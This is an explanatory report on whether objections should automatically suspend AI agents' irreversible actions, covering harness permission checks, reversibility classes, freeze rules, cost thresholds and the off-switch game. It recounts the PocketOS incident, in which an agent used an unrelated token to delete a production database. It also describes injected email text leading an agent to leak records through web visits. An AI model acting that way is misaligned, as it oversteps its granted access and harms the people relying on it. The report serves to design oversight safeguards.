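# Should an objection automatically suspend an AI agent's irreversible action?

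## Pending actions, objections and freezes

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages, changing records or making payments. The person who gave it the task does not have to approve each step. Most of these steps are easy to reverse, but some are irreversible, meaning nobody can undo their effects at an acceptable cost in the time available. Examples include paying a fraudster and deleting the only copy of a file. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a company with a good backup and a week to spare can recover from a deletion that would ruin a company with neither.

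Courts, governments and armies have long had to decide what happens when one party is about to do something irreversible and another objects. Sometimes the objection itself halts the action, sometimes the objector must first convince a judge, and often the objector can only sue afterwards. The same choice now arises for AI agents. Developers have given the person who runs an agent several ways to stop it, but have published much less about what an objection from anyone else should do. The question is whether such an objection should automatically suspend the action until someone has reviewed it.

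### How an agent acts

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), describes an agent that makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating this until it finishes or has to ask a person something.

The language model in this loop produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. At each step the model either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, which is a short structured text with the tool's name and inputs. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. One instruction from the user can set off hundreds of such calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges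 that usage of the word "harness" still varies. The part that matters for objections is the ordinary program code that passes proposed actions to the tools and can hold them back.

An agent writes a deletion as a line of text before anything is deleted. In between, the deletion is a pending action, meaning that the agent has proposed or scheduled it but has not carried it out.

How long a proposed action waits before it runs depends on the harness. LangChain, which makes a widely used toolkit for building agents, offers a component that checks each proposed call before any tool runs. If the call is on the developer's list, the component saves the agent's state and waits for a person to approve, edit or reject it. A call that nobody answers can stay pending indefinitely. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar pause in Codex, which lasts until the answer "allow" or "deny"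 comes back. If the developer hasn't set up such a check, the harness runs the tool immediately.

Real harnesses combine several checks. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, a proposed call first goes through hooks, which are small programs that a developer sets to run at this point. The harness then checks the call against a list of forbidden calls and a list of calls that need confirmation, applies the general permission mode, and checks a list of pre-approved calls. If none of these steps decides whether the call can run, the harness passes the decision to the application, which will often ask a person. A match on the forbidden list blocks the call even in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. In "auto" mode, a second AI model reviews actions such as shell commands and allows or blocks them.

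When a tool call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic's documentation. An objection that blocks one command may therefore leave the model other ways to make the same deletion.

### Where an objection can arrive

The earliest chance to intervene is at the planning stage. Claude Code has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews the full plan before the agent acts on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes seven points at which software could intervene, from when the plan is formed to when the audit record is written, and six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The last useful chance to intervene is just before the tool runs.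 *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the software that carries out a consequential action rechecks at that moment whether the action is permitted, so new information can still invalidate an approval given a few minutes earlier.

People often have little time to object. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, from the user's instruction until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent, so they were still paying attention. But they were at the screen, whereas somebody in another department would have to hear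 of the action and object within a minute or so, unless the harness delayed it.

That person also needs somewhere to send the objection. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but that human is the application's user. A colleague can write a message, and the agent may read it if the company chat is among its tools, but the model still has to weigh the message and can misjudge it. An objection bars the call regardless of the model's conclusion only if it reaches the harness.

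Few published designs give people a way to challenge an agent's action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and governance documents about systems that act on a user's behalf. Forty clearly described how the agent reaches its tools, and six clearly placed a checkpoint before the consequential action. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and get a review, and it was a general design for contestable AI with no running agent. The counts cover only what developers and researchers publish, so they may miss undisclosed controls, and a single coder did most of the classifying.

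### Objection, freeze and reviewer

An *objection* is a statement, by a person or a program, that a particular pending action should not go ahead. The belief that agents should never touch databases is a view on policy rather than an objection, because it is hard to say which tool call it would stop. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), the objectors are AI modules that vote on proposals, and an objection counts only if it specifies a concrete technical issue that the other modules can check.

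A *freeze* temporarily blocks an action while a *reviewer*, which may be a person, body or program, considers the objection and decides whether the action may proceed. Unlike a veto, a freeze doesn't settle who is right. The voting protocol just mentioned is closer to a veto, because a proposal cannot pass until the objecting module withdraws its objection or acknowledges a rebuttal. No third party resolves the disagreement, and the proposal fails if there is still no agreement after a fixed number of rounds.

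*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) gives the clearest account of what a temporary bar needs in software. Its "hold" applies to any action that lacks a required condition, not only to contested actions, but a freeze needs much the same parts. The hold records the missing condition, the event that would reopen the matter, a deadline, and what happens if the deadline passes. The system may then refuse the action, send it to a reviewer, or keep it on record as unresolved, but it never lets the action proceed by default. If the condition is met before the deadline, the system runs all its checks again, because someone may have withdrawn the agent's authority in the meantime.

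Freezes also differ in how they begin. An *automatic freeze* begins when someone objects, before anyone has judged the objection's merits. A *freeze on application* begins only if the objector persuades a reviewer to order it.

### Five rules for a contested action

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent finds a database that the engineers believe they retired last year and proposes a command to delete its 40,000 customer records. Before the command runs, an employee on another team writes that billing may still use the database. She has no proof, didn't give the agent its task, and may not know who did. If she is right and the deletion runs, the company can no longer invoice some of its customers and may never recover the records. Real agents have already caused accidents of this kind. If she is wrong, a freeze wastes some storage fees and part of somebody's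 afternoon.

The outcome depends on which of five rules the company has adopted.

| Rule | If nobody says anything | If somebody objects | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consent rule | The action does not happen | The action still needs approval, and the approver may give it despite the objection | Two-person rule for nuclear weapons |
| 2. Standstill period | The action goes ahead when a fixed wait ends | The action does not go ahead on schedule | Merger review in the United States |
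| 3. Automatic freeze | The action goes ahead | The action stops until a reviewer decides | Suspensive appeal, which by itself suspends the decision under appeal |
| 4. Freeze on application | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead unless the objector persuades a reviewer in time | Preliminary injunction, a court's order to hold off until it has decided the case |
| 5. Complaint afterwards | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead, and the objector can seek repair or compensation | Lawsuit for damages |

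Under a consent rule, the agent can't delete the records until a named person, such as the head of the data team, approves. The colleague's message can't stop the deletion by itself. It helps only if the head of the data team reads it before deciding, and she may approve the deletion out of habit without checking her messages first. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) applies the strict form of this rule to nuclear weapons, so that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act", but even there it makes an exception for emergencies that threaten people or the weapon.

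With a standstill period of one day, the agent announces the deletion on Monday and may carry it out on Tuesday. The colleague objects on Monday afternoon, so the records survive for now. If she had been on holiday, the agent would have deleted them. A standstill also needs a rule about whose objection counts. *How Mergers are Reviewed*, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, explains that merging companies in the United States generally wait 30 days before closing their deal. The FTC can extend the wait by demanding more information. A worried competitor can write to the agency but cannot extend the wait itself. If the period runs out, the companies may close the deal, whereas the expiry of a software hold never permits the action.

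An automatic freeze gives the colleague the most protection for the least effort. Her message stops the deletion as soon as the harness receives it. She only has to say that billing may use the database, and the reviewer has to find out whether it does. But the rule includes no waiting time, so if the agent runs the deletion one second after proposing it, her objection comes too late. In practice, an automatic freeze has to be combined with a standstill period or an approval prompt that gives her time to object. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing protocol for trade between agents, combines a freeze with a waiting period. A settlement stays provisional during a fixed appeal window, and an appeal within that window sends the matter back for verification and keeps the settlement from becoming final until there is a new decision.

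If the company freezes an action only on application, the colleague must find the reviewer and make a case before the agent reaches the command. Her hunch will probably not be enough. She needs evidence, such as an access log showing that billing's software read the database last week, but the person best placed to notice the mistake may not have access to the logs.

If billing can only complain afterwards, the deletion goes ahead. Billing discovers the loss when the invoices fail, asks for a restore and looks for somebody to hold responsible. Zhou and colleagues list review after execution as one of three common patterns of human oversight in agent systems, along with approval beforehand and triggers that halt the agent when it meets a risk signal. For an action that somebody can reverse, review afterwards may well take the least effort. For the customer records, how well it works depends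 on how much the backup can restore.

### The parts of the question

Whether rule 3 is the right one for agents depends on several things that people can disagree about separately.

One question is which actions a freeze should cover. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The typical case was an email to a customer. A freeze limited to such actions could therefore affect fewer than one call in a hundred. However, Claude classified each call in isolation, and deleting a live database can look the same as deleting one no longer in use. The engineers in the example may have confused the two.

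The company also has to decide whose objections count. The colleague is an employee with some knowledge of the matter, but the company could also accept objections from the billing team, a monitoring program, or the 40,000 customers. The customers never delegated anything to the agent, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that people in their position may not learn that an agent acted at all. Each added party might spot an error, but might also block the work out of caution or spite.

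*How long* a freeze should last depends partly on the scale of the action, since thirty days is tolerable for a merger but absurd for a task that takes 45 seconds. It also depends on what happens if the reviewer never answers. Some default outcome must then apply, and anyone who prefers that outcome has no reason to hurry the reviewer.

Last, a freeze causes delay, and it matters who bears it. The team that wanted the storage has to wait, while a wrong deletion harms billing and the customers. The colleague who objects loses nothing in either case unless the rule imposes a consequence on her. Some of her objections will stop actions that were in order, which are called false freezes. If the storage bill is large enough, somebody will ask for an override, a decision to proceed although her objection still stands.

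## Which actions cannot be undone

If a freeze is to cover only irreversible actions, the harness must recognise them before they run. It has to classify each pending action, and the class determines whether the default is to run it now, wait, or get somebody's approval. The text of the command is rarely enough to classify an action, because whether anyone can undo it depends mostly on circumstances, such as whether deleted data has a backup, whether the bank will reverse a payment, or whether someone has already read a message.

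### Four questions about undoing

The word "irreversible" covers four separate questions: whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how much money or effort that would require, how long it would take, and who could do it.

Suppose an agent deletes a file that the company backs up every night. An administrator can restore it in a few minutes, except for any changes made since the last backup. But the employee who gave the agent its task may not have access to the backups, in which case they can get the file back only when the administrator is at work.

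Deleting the sent copy of an email to a customer achieves nothing. The sender can follow it with a correction, which is easy and often good enough, but nobody can make the customer forget the first message. A bank transfer can in principle be fully reversed, since any euro can replace another, but only if the recipient or the banks cooperate. A supplier who receives a payment twice will usually return the surplus, but a fraudster may have moved the money on within hours. If a secret is published, the remedy depends on the secret. The company can change a leaked password, which makes the old one useless but doesn't undo whatever somebody did with it in the meantime. It can't do anything similar for a leaked medical diagnosis.

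*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Some actions that fail a condition are worse than others, so the paper's scheme has five classes, each with a suggested default.

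| Class | What undoing takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask each time |
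| R4, irreversible | Nothing helps: a disclosure, a permanent loss, or another consequence beyond recall or compensation | Never without explicit authorisation |

The file with a backup belongs in R1 if the agent's user can restore it and in R3 if only the administrator can. A transfer to a known supplier probably belongs in R3. The email belongs in R4 because any intended delivery to an outsider counts as irreversible under the scheme, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

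Sorting actions only by whether they can be undone puts a routine note to a customer in the same class as destroying a company's only database. That is defensible, since neither can be undone, but it doesn't show how much either matters. Waghmare and Sufi therefore judge severity separately. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that sorts actions by both reversibility and impact. They warn that coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. The next section discusses how to weigh the harm against the delay.

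### How ActionGuard sorts an action

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, sorts agents' actions by whether they can be undone. Its agents browse the web, run code and handle files, and every action they propose first passes through a component called ActionGuard. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes this check as having two stages.

ActionGuard's first stage uses a label that the developer assigned in advance to each type of action. Scrolling a page is "never irreversible", so ActionGuard lets it run. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user is asked to approve or reject it. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", since a click can open a menu or place an order. Only "maybe irreversible" actions go to the second stage, where a language model with its own instructions judges whether the action needs the user's approval. If it does, the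 user gets the same prompt; otherwise the action goes ahead.

The division saves a lot of work, because the model doesn't have to examine every scroll. But if a developer wrongly labels an action "never irreversible", neither the judge nor the user will check it. The judge also can't base its classification on facts it doesn't have, such as whether a backup of the 40,000 customer records exists.

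Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, by contrast, sorts calls without using a model. It looks the tool up in a registry and applies rules to the inputs, so the same tool can fall into different classes depending on the inputs. Any call it doesn't recognise is classed as R4. Rules that lower the class must identify a narrow, known form of the command. A database command can't be put in a lower class just because it begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, since such a command can call functions that change data. The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks. Those answers came from the classifier's own rules, so the checks show that the program works as written but not whether the classes are right.

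### Who vouches for a tool's label

Many agents get their tools from other people's software, through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol. The server's author can attach four hints to each tool. The most relevant is the destructive hint, which shows whether a tool may destroy or overwrite something or only adds to it. The others cover whether the tool only reads, whether it reaches outside parties, and whether repeating a call is safe. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive.

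Only a server's author vouches for the hints in its tool annotations. A Model Context Protocol blog post on these annotations (2026) says that applications must distrust them unless they trust the server, because a server can label a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on its own labels, but it has little reason to trust the labels on a server somebody found online.

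Many tools have no label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8 per cent of 2,766 tools had no hints, and that servers labelled either all their tools or none. An application that applies the cautious default treats every tool on an unlabelled server as destructive, even one that checks the weather. If it ignores the default, it lets deletion tools through as well. Labels also have no effect unless the application acts on them. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), 32 of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect models to MCP servers have no approval step by default.

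Even an accurate destructive hint has no field for how to reverse the action, who has the authority to reverse it, what reversal costs or when the chance expires. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined hints on 98,291 tools and concluded that the vocabulary can't fully express any of the properties that a safe recovery needs. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints of 481 tools into their five classes and compared the result with their own draft labels. The two differed for 118 tools, and ten tools with a read-only hint had a draft label of irreversible. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the draft labels.

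### How accurately do models classify reversibility?

A direct test would have a model predict whether each action can be undone, carry out the action, try to undo it, and compare the result with the prediction. The studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this test, but none fully carries it out.

In Waghmare and Sufi's study, one of the two rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The 51 per cent match rate does not measure accuracy, because AI had also helped to draft the registry and neither set of labels was ground truth. Many of the differences came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. But the AI made at least one plain error, rating a browser search tool as having no effect when it could write its output to a file. *When Neither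 Side Confirms* also used language models to label tools, and found that they counted some reversible actions as destructive. Both results lean towards caution, which would produce needless freezes more often than missed ones, but they are too limited to rely on.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents did their jobs with a reversibility check in place. The check searches a hand-written catalogue for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. In simulated airline customer service, all six models scored higher with this check than with a critic based on a language model. But across three kinds of customer service, the check beat having no safeguard in only eight of 18 comparisons, and the two strongest models did worse with it than with no safeguard in the airline tasks. The scores are based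 on completed tasks, so they don't show how often either method judged reversibility correctly.

Waghmare and Sufi's attempts to undo actions may be more instructive. They had labelled saving a version in Git, a program that tracks changes to code, as restorable. The documented undo worked in the ordinary case, but when the user was halfway through merging two versions, it brought the files back and lost the record of the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Even a model with complete information about the command "close tab" could therefore misjudge whether it can be undone, because the answer also depends on the browser.

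### How common irreversible actions are

Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent amounts to roughly 8,000 irreversible calls in its random sample. The company checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, but its staff could not inspect the underlying records because of privacy limits.

The figure is a share of calls, but people care about whole tasks. If a task takes 100 calls and irreversible ones are scattered at random, the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that chance. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long programming tasks with hundreds of file edits, and software engineering made up almost half the sample.

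Waghmare and Sufi got a quite different result when they replayed 1,209 recorded runs from tests in fields such as banking, travel and customer service. A rule that stopped every call at R2 or above would have stopped 1,904 of the 8,761 calls, about 22 per cent. That rule also covers actions that aren't strictly irreversible, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing, but a bank that plans for one freeze per hundred calls could face many more.

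Anthropic's count could be too high or too low. Claude could not tell a real payment from one in a test, so some of the 8,000 actions may have been harmless. It also looked at each call separately, so it would miss damage that builds up over several calls. The sample covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and use is changing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 tools in which the share of use involving tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026.

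### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms relied on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes.

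In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, which Railway's API carried out immediately without requiring confirmation, and the database was gone in nine seconds.

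The backups seemed to go with it. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, since Railway kept them in the same volume. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the request triggered a chain of deletions that made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site. As far as Crane knew, his newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while customers arrived for cars that the firms had no record of renting to them.

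More than 30 hours after an AI agent deleted a company's entire database, the cloud provider Railway still couldn't tell the company whether the data could be recovered. On Monday, Railway recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

For the purposes of a freeze, the deletion was irreversible on Friday afternoon, even though Railway recovered the data on Monday. Crane could not restore it himself, and his customers needed their bookings the next morning, but Railway's recovery took about three days. The rental firms had also been working from the old backup in the meantime, so simply restoring Friday's database would have erased anything they had entered since.

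Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the other route, where the same deletion took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and delayed the deletion of backups too. Nobody could have objected in the nine seconds the deletion took, but Crane noticed the loss and contacted the company within ten minutes, so under the new rule he could have undone it himself.

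Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that the process didn't make the choice obvious, and said Railway would revisit it. In September, Railway announced a command that restores an earlier version of a database as a separate copy, leaving the current one intact (*Changelog #0306*, 2026).

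### Moving actions out of the irreversible class

With Railway's fix, the agent's command now only marks the data for deletion, and the data is permanently deleted 48 hours later. An objection can still be in time long after the agent has finished its job, provided that somebody looks within those two days and the agent has no command for permanently deleting the data early.

Outgoing mail can also be held back. An "undo send" button works because the mail program holds the message for some seconds after the user presses send. An agent's harness could hold it for an hour, or until a related decision is final. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends a job offer while the approval is still pending, and the approval then fails. If the harness had kept the letter as a draft, there would be nothing to withdraw. Holding messages doesn't suit every task, because an agent that negotiates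 a price has to send its offer to learn the other side's answer.

When an agent edits something, it can work on a staging copy, which a person compares with the original before the changes take effect. Alternatively, the harness can save the earlier state just before the action. Waghmare and Sufi allow such a saved copy to move an action into R1, but only if the harness confirms that the copy exists before the action runs, and never for a payment or a disclosure. Rewinding the agent itself is no substitute for these copies. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's accumulated information, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the changes the agent has made in the world.

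Undoing an action can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. To undo the agent's edit, the harness restored the saved copy, which erased the other person's work in all four test files. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, and when both edits touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for someone to resolve. An undo command is therefore a pending action like any other, and a person whose work it could erase may have good reason to object.

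Some tasks involve several outside companies, and no single saved copy can restore all their records. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987 for long database operations. It divides a task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs them with compensating steps C₁, C₂ and so on. If the task fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ to C₁. Compensating is weaker than restoring. Cancelling a hotel room, for example, may leave a fee and will leave a record.

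Trofimov and Novikov describe a trip with a budget of €1,500. An agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the trip. It gets the hotel money back, but the flight is non-refundable. It would be better to reserve the hotel with free cancellation, get a price for the flight, check the total and buy the ticket last. The hotel reservation is then the last step that can be undone, and a harness that marks it can wait for objections before the agent buys the ticket. Any step after the purchase should be one the agent can retry until it works, because the purchase cannot be undone.

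Compensation also requires knowing what happened. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. Repeating the request could pay the bill twice, and refunding it could return money that nobody paid. The agent has to find out first, and many tools give it no way to do so.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Suppose the agent cutting storage costs deletes the old backup of the customer database and then deletes the live database. If the harness labeled both steps at the start of the job, it would correctly label each one reversible, because anyone could make a new backup from the live database or restore the live database from the backup. But once the backup is gone, deleting the live database destroys the records.

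The harness therefore has to classify each action again when its turn comes, against whatever the earlier steps have left behind. Kang and colleagues do part of this by rebuilding their picture of the current state at every turn. They score a sequence by its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

Each φ lies between 0 and 1. An irreversible step scores 0, and a step that can only be compensated for loses points for whatever compensation doesn't restore. The program blocks anything that scores below 0.80. A sequence's score is the lowest of its steps' scores, so one irreversible step brings the whole sequence to 0, as it should, but the score doesn't reflect how losses add up across steps. If cancelling a booking costs a tenth of its price and scores 0.9, a sequence of twenty such bookings also scores 0.9, although cancelling them all costs as much as two bookings.

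An agent that has read customer records can leak them through the address of a web page it opens, even though reading the records changes nothing and opening a page usually changes nothing either. Malicious text in an email could instruct it to do this. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any call that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 recorded attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the rule stopped all of them, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing stopped 18. It added only nine stops across the 1,209 ordinary runs. The whole advantage came from treating web visits as possible leaks.

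With delayed deletion, data can also become unrecoverable without a final command. If the agent marks the backup for deletion on Monday and the database on Tuesday, and each remains recoverable for 48 hours, the backup disappears on Wednesday and the database on Thursday. By then the agent may have finished, leaving no tool call for the harness to check. Unless the system lists the scheduled deletions as pending actions, a colleague who objects on Wednesday evening, while the database is still recoverable, has no action to attach her objection to.

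## Weighing a wrong action against a needless delay

Suppose the harness has correctly classified deleting the customer records as irreversible, and the colleague has objected in time. Whether the company should suspend the deletion depends on how much harm a wrong deletion and a needless delay would each cause, and on how likely the colleague is to be right.

### The threshold for a freeze

Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, given that somebody has objected. Let H be the loss if a wrong action goes through, and D the loss from delaying a right one. Assume for now that the review is always correct.

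| | The action is wrong (chance p) | The action is right (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Let it run | Lose H | Lose nothing |
| Freeze it | Lose nothing | Lose D |

Letting the action run costs pH on average, and freezing it costs (1 − p)D. A freeze therefore pays when

pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D / (H + D)

Suppose that losing the records would cost the company $200,000 in invoices it can never send, and that each day of delay costs $500 in storage fees and staff time. The company should then freeze the deletion for a day if the colleague's chance of being right is above 500/200,500, or about 0.25 per cent. If a good backup exists and restoring it would cost $2,000 in staff time, the threshold rises to 500/2,500, or 20 per cent.

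To estimate p, the probability that an objection is correct, suppose that 1 per cent of the deletions the agent proposes are wrong, and that colleagues object to 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Out of 10,000 deletions, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. Colleagues object to 60 of the wrong ones and 495 of the right ones, so 60 of the 555 objections are correct, and p is about 10.8 per cent.

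About 11 per cent of the freezes would stop a wrong deletion, and the rest would be needless. A one-day freeze breaks even at 0.25 per cent without a backup and at 20 per cent with one, so the same message from the same person justifies a freeze only when there is no backup. Without backups, the 495 needless days of delay would cost $247,500, but the 60 wrong deletions would have cost $12 million. With backups, the wrong deletions would have cost only $120,000, and the company would spend more on freezes than it saved.

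D grows with the length of the freeze. For the deletion without a backup, pH is about $21,600, and at $500 a day the expected cost of delay exceeds it after about 48 days. With a backup, the expected cost of delay exceeds pH after about half a day. These limits apply when the company fixes the length of the freeze beforehand. A reviewer who has already taken 47 days shouldn't release the deletion on day 48 just because the budget has run out, since the cost of those days can't be recovered. The reviewer should then consider only what another day would cost and whether it is likely to bring an answer.

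The harm from a delay also rarely grows at a steady rate. If an agent is about to submit a bid due at five o'clock, a freeze until four may do no harm, but a freeze until six may lose the contract.

Of the 9,445 deletions that draw no objection, 40 are wrong. That is about 0.42 per cent, still above the threshold of 0.25 per cent, so a company with these costs and no backup should spend a day checking every deletion, even when nobody objects. With D at $500, an objection changes the right decision only if the possible loss is between about $4,100 and $118,000. Below that range, the company should let the deletion run despite the objection, and above it, the company needs a consent rule or a standstill period whether or not anyone is likely to object.

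### The same rule in American courts

Judges face this choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf argued in 1978 that a court should choose whichever course minimises the expected irreparable harm that the law doesn't justify. Judge Richard Posner turned the idea into a formula in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a federal appeal about surgical staplers. The manufacturer had told dealers that its distributor no longer represented it, although the distributor believed that their contract had just renewed itself. The distributor sued and obtained a preliminary injunction, and the manufacturer appealed. Posner wrote that a judge in this position must "minimize the costs of being mistaken", and should grant the injunction only if

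P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff without an injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant with one. Hp and Hd correspond to H and D. A plaintiff with a 40 per cent chance of winning should therefore get the injunction if its harm would be more than one and a half times the defendant's, even though it will probably lose the case. Harm to third parties also counts, so H for the customer records should include what the customers would lose.

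Brooks (2023) reports that nearly all legal academics favour this test, but argues that it is incoherent. In his view, the law already weighs the harms when it decides who is in the right, so a court that multiplies the chance of being right by the size of the harm is mixing two scales. He compares such a court to a doctor who diagnoses obesity by multiplying a patient's body mass index by their waist measurement.

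This criticism matters little when a deletion may destroy records the company needs, because p is the chance of losing those records and H is the size of that loss. It matters more if the colleague objects that the agent had no authority to delete anything. If the records are worthless, H is close to zero, so the formula would almost never justify a freeze, however sure she was that the deletion was unauthorised. A company that cares about authority for its own sake has to include a value for the breach in H or handle it under a separate rule.

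### What the review has to find out

Reviews miss things. If a review catches a wrong action with probability r, a freeze saves only rH, and the condition becomes

p > D / (rH + D)

If the reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5 per cent for the deletion without a backup, and from 20 to 33 per cent for the deletion with one. If the reviewer catches none (r = 0), a freeze is never worthwhile. Even a poor reviewer can justify freezing the deletion without a backup. At p = 10.8 per cent, a one-day freeze breaks even if the review catches about one error in 48. The company also pays for the reviewer's time, even when the objection is mistaken.

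Economists have a name for what a good review adds. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea of option value into environmental economics in 1974. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a piece of land that a planner can develop now or preserve for one more period. Development is irreversible, and by the next period the planner will know what each use is worth. Call those later values a and b. A planner who waits and learns can expect E[max(a, b)], the average of whichever turns out larger. A planner who must settle the later use today gets max(E[a], E[b]), the larger of the two averages. Learning can't make the expected result worse, because a planner who has learned something can still make the choice she would have made without it:

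E[max(a, b)] ≥ max(E[a], E[b])

The difference between the two sides is the option value. Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if it brings information while the choice is still open.

Suppose nobody could ever find out whether billing uses the customer records. Deleting them now would carry an expected loss of about $21,600, while keeping them for a year would carry one of about $163,000 in needless costs, so the company should delete them despite the colleague's objection. If a day's check would settle the question, the expected loss would fall to $446, the cost of the delay. The information is worth about $21,600, or $21,200 after subtracting that cost. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes these two quantities, which earlier writers had often treated as one. The net figure is the relevant one for a freeze.

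Brooks gives a starker case. A judge is narrowly inclined to let an execution go ahead, but sees a 40 per cent chance that further evidence would persuade her that the death penalty is unconstitutional. She should grant a stay, even though she would allow the execution if she had to make a final decision today.

Option value can be a small part of the calculation. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than properly pricing the forests' ordinary benefits. A company that has never estimated the value of its customer records should probably do that first.

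### The off-switch game

The same inequality appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models whether a machine has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let the action proceed or switch the robot off.

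If U is the action's value to the human and stopping it has value 0, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for the human's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the robot can achieve at most max(E[U], 0) without the human. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. A robot that shares the human's goals has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

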